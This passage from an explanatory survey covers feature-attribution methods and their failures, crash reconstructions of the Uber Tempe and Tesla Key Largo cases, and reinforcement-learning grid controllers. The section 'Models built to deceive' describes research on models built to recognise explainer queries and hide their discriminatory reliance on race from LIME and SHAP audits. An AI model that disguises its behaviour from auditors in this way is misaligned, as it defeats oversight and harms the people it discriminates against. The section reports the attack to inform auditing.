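The slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.5 for each late bill up to a maximum of 1. An applicant with four late bills has a score of 1, but the slope there is zero because a fifth bill would make no difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) dealt with this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x̄ to the actual input:

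IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of no late bills, the slope is 0.5 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average slope of 0.25 by four late bills gives 1, so the method attributes the whole score to late bills. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness that SHAP also has.

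Someone has to choose the baseline, which for images is often solid black. A black pixel then gets an attribution score of zero, however much it affects the network's output.

### Saliency maps and randomised networks

Attributions for an image form a saliency map, which is brightest where the pixels supposedly matter most. Researchers often judged these maps by whether the bright area looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a more demanding test. A map that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is removed, so they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps.

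Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores soon lost all relation to the original, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and found that an analyst could still mistake the integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones. Several maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained network.

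*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task had influenced these results. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. This weakens the evidence against the method, but it also suggests that the check cannot show which method is better.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested a well-known use of saliency maps. An earlier study had credited one method with revealing that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, to half of each in another, and to none in a third. Networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.92 on images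 where the watermark helped identify the animal, but only 0.79 on images where it did not.

All five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been a clue in training or had appeared equally on cats and dogs explained at most 3%.

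The watermark's scores were barely higher for networks that depended on it than for networks to which it was useless. This is more damaging than the high scores for a useless watermark, which may be correct, because a network can respond to something useless and a faithful method should show this. A bright watermark on a saliency map is therefore poor evidence of reliance by itself, but it is a reason to remove the watermark from the image and run the network again.

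### Models built to deceive

Those experiments involved honest models. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built dishonest ones, exploiting the artificial people that both methods create. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from artificial ones and combined two models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model f used only a sensitive input such as race, while ψ used harmless inputs. LIME and SHAP mostly received outputs from ψ. The table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise moved the top attribution score away from the sensitive input when ψ used one harmless input.

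| Data | Sensitive input | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in 1,994 communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool when ψ used two harmless inputs, with the attack's success rate falling to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. The combined model used against SHAP also matched f on only 75% to 91% of real records, while the one used against LIME matched f on all of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor with the lender's real decisions could already compare refusal rates by race. This simple check would expose the disguised model, which still discriminates against real people, much as ProPublica's comparison exposed the disparity in COMPAS.

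A lender can alter SHAP scores without changing the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping ages into bands before calculating the scores can change how important age appears, and that someone can design the bands to cause this change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) measured the effect. Banding changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP scores with no change of class. The paper proves that banding is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person of slightly different age, against slightly different background data. The scores are correct for that person, but an auditor can't interpret them without a record of the bands.

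### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another indicated that it had counted against it.

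The team then compared six methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images divided into patches. The team also showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

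*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are only apparent, because methods with different baselines or different ways of removing an input compute different quantities. For the flags, 0.06 from LIME and 0.5 from SHAP are both correct for the quantity each method computes. But this does little to help an applicant if the lender can choose which quantity to report.

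The choice of attribution method matters for American credit refusal notices, which must give the principal reasons. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs for the model as a whole but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP.

### A score of zero

Exact Shapley values from an honest model can still mislead. Suppose a learned model sets a surcharge on a loan's interest rate, in percentage points:

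| | Permanent job | No permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantor | 0 | 4 |

An applicant with both a guarantor and a permanent job pays a surcharge of 1 point. If the four combinations of guarantor and job status are equally common, the average surcharge is 1.5 points. Adding the guarantor first lowers the expected surcharge to 1, and adding the job then changes nothing. Adding the job first lowers it to 0.5, and adding the guarantor then raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the job changes the expected surcharge by −0.5 and the guarantor by 0.

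Yet her job makes no difference as long as she has a guarantor, and without the guarantor she would pay no surcharge. The zero comes from people with neither a job nor a guarantor, whose surcharge of 4 distorts the average. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) explains how to construct such cases at will, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends them to models with continuous inputs and outputs.

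### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this weakness affects every method that is both complete, as defined above, and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect.

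Take one person, one input and a range around its current value. Someone wants to use the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model in that range, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. Whatever rule they use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second hypothesis is true. Each figure is the worst case among the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. No rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss that ignores the attribution.

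The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the chosen range, and that the class of possible models includes certain functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these assumptions, one can leave a model unchanged near the person's input and change it further away until the attribution takes any desired value. The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear, for which the scores are reliable.

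Real training may never produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

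### Querying the model directly

The same paper has a more encouraging result. Once someone has defined the question, they can change the input, run the model and look at the output. For a test of whether the output responds to one input, n random trials give a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest response worth detecting and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ at 0.05, ε at 0.01 and L at 1, five trials are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. For ten inputs that vary together, the paper estimates that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach suits questions about only a few inputs.

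Legal questions about a decision are often narrow, such as whether the lender would have accepted the applicant without the court judgment. An expert can answer this by deleting the judgment from her record and rerunning the saved model, as in the replay of the water tank flood. This test gives different results for the two-flag rules, which SHAP could not distinguish.

### Shapley values for a policy

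Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that Shapley values can divide among the inputs of a reinforcement learning controller.

| What the values divide | Question about the water tank |
|---|---|
| The probability of an action | How much did the level reading contribute to the pump running? |
| The predicted value of a state | How much did the reading contribute to the estimate of future reward? |
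| The reward to expect from the state onwards | How much did use of the reading here help or harm performance? |

Suppose the controller runs the pump in 20% of all hours, 50% of hours when the tank reads half full, 60% of 5 a.m. hours, and every hour when both conditions hold. The level reading's attribution is the average of 0.5 − 0.2 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.35, and the hour's attribution is 0.45. They add up to 0.8, the full rise from 20% to 100%.

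On the night of the flood, the sensor had stuck at half full. The false reading might raise both the probability of pumping and the predicted value, because the controller had no indication of a fault. A simulation that included the fault could show that using the reading lowered the actual reward, but an investigator given only the predicted value might conclude that the sensor was helping. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier applications often confused these quantities, and none of those applications explained actual performance.

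The performance calculation withholds inputs from the controller in one chosen state and leaves the policy unchanged everywhere else. It does not locate the fatal decision, so the investigator has to choose which hour to examine. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra input and the calculation involves every state. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train further networks to estimate the values. This makes larger problems manageable, but a court would then need evidence that those networks are accurate too.

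### Marks against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (April 2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including stability and resistance to manipulation. They weighted each property by how firmly they judged the Act to require it and calculated an overall score between 0 and 1. SHAP scored highest for technical documentation (0.76), instructions and human oversight (0.84), and explanations to affected people (0.80). LIME got the lowest mark for both stability and resistance to manipulation.

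The ranking is weak evidence. ChatGPT produced the marks, which the three researchers then reviewed and changed, and they warn that the scores only compare the ten methods and do not prove compliance. They gave exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 both for including only inputs that matter and for missing none. The surcharge example is a counterexample to both, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, published the same month, gives others. SHAP's 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation also looks too high given Slack and colleagues' results. The list of what each provision seems to demand is more useful. In it, stability and the inclusion of every relevant input are mandatory under every provision.

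### The case for interpretable models

The assessment left out models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use these for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. In Slack and colleagues' summary of her argument, after-the-fact explanations are not necessarily faithful and present correlations rather than the original computation. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, but one that doesn't is wrong for some people, and an applicant can't easily tell whether she is one of them.

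Rudin also disputed the claim that readable models must be less accurate. On COMPAS data, three if-then rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as the commercial score. The argument is persuasive for credit decisions, where the inputs are mostly meaningful facts in a table.

People usually defend complex models by saying that they are often more accurate, as Lundberg and Lee maintain, as do Krishna and colleagues. A lender can test this by training a simple model and a complex one on its own data. If the difference in accuracy is negligible, the lender has little excuse for using the opaque model. If the complex model is much more accurate, refusing to use it also harms people, including applicants whom the simple model would wrongly reject.

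Other replies question how much readable models help. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds of significant inputs. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. A readable model can also discriminate through inputs that correlate with race. These are good reasons to test readable models as thoroughly as opaque ones, but they don't make SHAP or LIME more faithful.

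Rudin's proposal to use inherently interpretable models is harder to apply when the inputs are pixels or the output is a sequence of actions. Engineers can sometimes train a decision tree to imitate a controller, but no short list of rules can recognise a cyclist in a camera image.

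## Car crashes reconstructed from recorded data

A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from recorded data. The main account is its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes and does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

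### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The system used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from any goal attached to that class and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions, which give its speed and direction). The system normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave an "other" no goal and treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system ignored its tracking history and treated it as new.

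| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
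| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the system did not predict that she would be even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, or fully in it until 1.2 seconds before. Each reclassification discarded the tracking history that showed her moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle.

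Even a correct classification might not have been enough. Uber had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the system's possible goals for pedestrians, although the system could sometimes predict such a path from the speed of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Such crossings were foreseeable, since Uber trained its backup drivers to expect jaywalkers.

### The delay before braking

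At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, a design feature called action suppression. Uber had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard when the system detected a hazard that did not exist, as it sometimes did. Vasquez received no alert when the delay began.

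After the delay, the system could brake at up to 7 m/s² (0.71 g), but only if this would prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay looks like the worst of these choices, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it alone would have achieved little. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Full use of the permitted braking from that moment would have given an impact speed of

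v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph

But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have been just enough to stop it in time, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. After the crash Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

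The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 also either avoided it or slowed down considerably.

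### Logs, design descriptions and testimony

The timeline comes from the driving system's logs and from a sensor-data playback that Uber prepared at the investigators' request. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which stored 8 to 15 seconds of data. They could not check the classifications this way because only Uber's system recorded them.

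The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which contains the technical findings behind the timeline, lists an Uber executive and a Volvo executive as members of the investigating group. It explains the rules for tracking history and braking but does not mention any inspection of the source code. The logs fit those rules because the history is missing after every reclassification and the suppression lasts one second. So investigators had good evidence of what the design did in this crash, but depended largely on Uber for the reasons behind it.

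The logs also helped check what people said. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Records from her phone and a streaming service showed that a video was playing throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, but not what she was looking at. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

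Video from the front of the car could easily have misled a court, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have seen her 3.9 seconds before impact, once the car left a bend, and could have stopped by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds.

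### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the county attorney there, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter gives no reasons for this finding, so it does not show whether the complexity of the software played any part.

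The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but made too little use of them. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Uber might have noticed this habit before anyone died if it had monitored footage from earlier trips more closely, which would have required no knowledge of neural networks.

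### Benavides v. Tesla and the missing snapshot

Uber gave investigators its data, but after a fatal Tesla crash the following year, the injured survivor and the victim's family spent years trying to get the equivalent data from Tesla.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

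The car packaged its sensor video and other data into a "collision snapshot" and uploaded it to Tesla within about three minutes, according to a chronology that the electric vehicle site Electrek compiled from the trial transcript. Court documents reported by Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* show that Tesla's server confirmed receiving the file and that the car marked its own copy for deletion, a standard procedure in Teslas. An engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably also deleted the copy in the company's central database.

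Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. Tesla later claimed that it could not find the identifiers it needed to locate the snapshot on its servers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) recounted in a pre-trial order that the company had concluded the car never sent the snapshot.

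The plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police in 2024. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but this could have started a software update and endangered the evidence. The plaintiffs instead hired the hacker greentheonly, who worked from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation of the upload.

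Tesla acknowledged at trial that it had the data all along, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony that someone had deleted it. Its lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

### The verdict and the appeal

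The jury watched a video, reconstructed from the data, that showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away while planning a path straight through the parked SUV. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. At 62 mph a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so a warning given when the car detected the pedestrian would have come very late. Both arguments therefore depend on what McGee or the car could have recognised earlier.

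In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The main alleged design defects were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers from the verdict that the jury accepted these theories. Neither theory required explaining why the network had produced that path.

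The missing data may have contributed to the punitive award, but the verdict can't confirm this because it gives no reasons. Tesla called the dispute over the data "irrelevant" when it asked for a new trial, but someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's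 appeal, still listed the case as pending in August on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The Tesla recorded the crash in detail and sent the record to a server before the police arrived. The record did not help the plaintiffs for more than five years, because the company they were suing controlled the server and most of the expertise needed to read the car's computers. A court order to hand over a file is of limited use if the company says the file does not exist. The EU's new product liability rules address this imbalance with court-ordered disclosure and presumptions against defendants who fail to comply.

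Data in the wrecked car can be as important as data on the server. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advised owners to make their insurers keep a crashed car until someone has established what happened. Keeping the car may not be enough in future because, according to greentheonly, Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data so much that he could no longer extract it from a car that crashed today.

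### What cars have to record

Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. US federal rules do not require manufacturers to fit one, but they specify what any fitted recorder must store, including speed, braking, throttle position and whether the driver wore a seat belt. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a rule that extends the required pre-crash data from five seconds to 20 and raises the recording rate from two readings a second to ten.

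Twenty seconds would easily cover the Tempe timeline, but the required data includes no camera images, detected objects or predicted paths. A recorder that met only the federal minimum would therefore show that the car failed to brake, but not that its software had mistaken a woman for a vehicle. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, but they can report only what their cars have recorded.

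California requires more from autonomous vehicles that companies deploy on its roads. They must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must remain available for three years. An investigator could replay the scene from this data but would still need the software that was running at the time, which the provision does not require the company to preserve. The provision also does not cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, which a human must supervise.

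The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. A separate United Nations regulation covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on certain roads without constant supervision. Cars with these systems must log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use. These entries help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, which often decides who is liable. They do not include what the system detected, and a version number is useful for a replay only if the manufacturer still has that version and will provide it. The AI Act's logging duties add little, because the Act largely leaves cars to vehicle legislation.

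### Why the classifier failed

The Tempe investigation seems to support the view that good records make interpretability unnecessary. Investigators identified the discarded tracking history, the missing crossing goal, the delayed braking and the disabled Volvo system without looking inside a neural network. Uber could correct these problems without knowing why the classifier had failed. Its updated system kept the tracking history when a classification changed, so a misclassification no longer erased the evidence of where a person was heading.

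This view is mostly right for deciding who is liable. A court can judge whether it was reasonable to discard the history or leave one distracted person in charge of the car, even if nobody can explain the classifications. The view is less convincing when a regulator must decide whether the car should return to the road.

The NTSB gives two reasons why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The first is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This explains why the system predicted her path wrongly better than it explains why it misclassified her, because the system assigned an object a goal only after classifying it. The second reason, that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, is true but does not explain this failure.

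Several explanations are plausible. The bicycle may have obscured the outline of her body, or the training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles. The fault may even have been in the conventional rules for combining the three sensors. More training examples would help with some of these problems but would not fix a bad rule.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. The new version contained many changes, so the result does not show which of them corrected the classification. A more informative test would have kept the old classifier and changed only the written rule about tracking history, to see whether that change alone could have saved her.

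The classifier's errors also affected the design choices that investigators criticised. Uber delayed braking because the system raised false alarms, and braking hard for a nonexistent hazard is also dangerous. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The figures don't show how many of those test cars had braked unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. How readily a car can brake at higher speeds depends on how often its perception system is wrong, and in which situations.

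Engineers can investigate this with the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They can remove the bicycle from the recorded scene, change the lighting or turn the pedestrian to face the car, then rerun the saved classifier. However, producing realistic lidar data for an altered scene is difficult.

Estimating how often the mistake would recur takes many more cases. If a classifier gets all of n independent test cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After correctly classifying 300 people pushing bicycles, it could therefore still have an error rate of 1%, and even this bound holds only if the test cases resemble the people the car will meet. Miles driven are a poor substitute for such tests. Uber's fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but few of those trips can have included someone pushing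 a bicycle across the road at night.

A faithful explanation of the network would make testing more efficient. If engineers knew that it recognised pedestrians mainly by their legs, they could focus their tests on people whose legs were hidden behind bicycles, prams or shopping trolleys. Saliency maps might suggest that the network relies on legs, but engineers would still have to check this on altered scenes.

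## Electricity grid controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Engineers can simulate an electricity grid accurately enough to try out millions of decisions on it. Researchers have used such simulations to train controllers that keep power lines from overloading by changing how the parts of the grid connect.

### Relieving an overloaded line

A transmission grid carries high-voltage electricity from power stations to towns and factories, and its lines meet at substations. Each line can carry only a limited current because current heats it. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Operators therefore try to keep the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it would stay within its limits if any single component failed.

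The usual remedy for congestion is redispatch, in which the operator pays some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024 (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026, *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*). The operator can instead switch connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. Lines, generators and consumers connect to metal bars in the substation called busbars. Many substations have two, normally joined by a switch. If the operator opens the switch and divides the lines between the two bars, power that used to cross the substation has to take another route.

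The difficulty is the number of ways to do this. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) give a formula in *RL2Grid* for a substation with two busbars, L lines, G generators and C consumers:

N = 2^(L+G+C−1) − 2^(G+C) − 1

The first term counts every way of dividing the elements between two interchangeable bars, and the subtraction mainly removes arrangements that leave one bar without a line. A substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 arrangements, and a large substation can have more than 65,000. On one real European grid, Westerbeck and colleagues counted over 10¹⁹ ways to combine up to three substation changes with two line disconnections.

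Operators can't search this space one switch at a time because the switches interact. In a case from the same grid, no single change helped, but two substation splits together, or one split with two disconnections, cut the overload from 1,269 megawatts to about 160.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French grid operator RTE built Grid2Op, the simulator behind the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which ran annually from 2019 to 2023. The first competition used a grid of 14 substations. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded that real-time control by switching was possible, especially with reinforcement learning, but still well short of the optimum.

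*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that about 15 entrants in the 2020 robustness track scored above 25, the score of a rule-based expert system. Only about half as many beat the baseline in the other track, which used a larger grid. Reinforcement learning did not dominate every year. Rule-based and brute-force programs also took several top-three places, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026).

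The entrants chose their own inputs and lists of permitted actions, which makes their results hard to compare. RL2Grid standardises both. A controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, and its survival rate is the average share of the month that passes before the grid collapses. The table shows the results for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, alone and with two hand-written rules. Under both rules, the neural network acts only when a line exceeds 95% of its limit. The second rule also restores the original connections in calm periods.

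| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the waiting rule | With the restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random line failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

No other algorithm in this comparison exceeded 0.29 on the larger grids. Training stopped after 48 hours, so longer runs might do better. But these were the easiest versions of the tasks, with only 50 permitted actions, and real grids can have thousands of connection points.

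Marchesini and colleagues chose the permitted actions by trying them in simulation and ranking them by how long the grid survived. If a controller fails to take a switching action that would have prevented a blackout, the reason may be that the action was not on its permitted list.

### The AlphaZero-inspired controller

In August 2026 Zetto and colleagues reported much better results on the 14-substation grid. Their controller follows AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. When a line gets close to its limit, the controller simulates sequences of switches. At each step of the search it selects the action a with the highest

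Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the action's average reward in the search so far, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of exploration. The sum covers all actions b available in state s. The second term steers the search towards actions with a high P that it has rarely tried. The network then learns to imitate the first action of the sequence that kept the grid running longest.

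The best version survived an average of 98.43% of a 28-day test, compared with 91.80% for the best PPO variant and 10.5% for doing nothing. These figures average the best point from each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate performance. Training took about 40 million steps, compared with about 100,000 for the PPO variant, and the method has not been tested on larger grids.

The winning reward was the simplest. It gave the controller 1 for every step in which the grid ran, and 0 for a collapse or an illegal action. A reward that combined four goals achieved only 56% survival. The weakness of the simple reward is that it does not penalize a severe overload as long as the grid survives.

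A version of the search without guidance from the network did nearly as well as the original design and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physics than in the learned policy. If so, a log of the alternatives the search simulated could help an investigator more than an analysis of the network.

### Policy distillation with VIPER

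Policy distillation trains a simpler, readable model to imitate a complex policy. The best-known method for decision trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record the situations it meets.
2. Label each situation with the network's action.
3. Draw a sample from the records, favouring situations where a wrong action costs most.
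4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Run the tree in the simulator, label the situations it meets with the network's actions, and add them to the records.
6. Repeat from step 3, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

Step 5 matters because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn how to get out of them. The weight in step 3 is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions:

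w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

Suppose an invented grid produces these 1,000 records, and the network acts only when line A is above 90% of its limit.

| Situation | Records | Best value | Worst value | Weight | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A at 90% or below | 950 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 39% |
| Line A above 90% | 50 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 61% |

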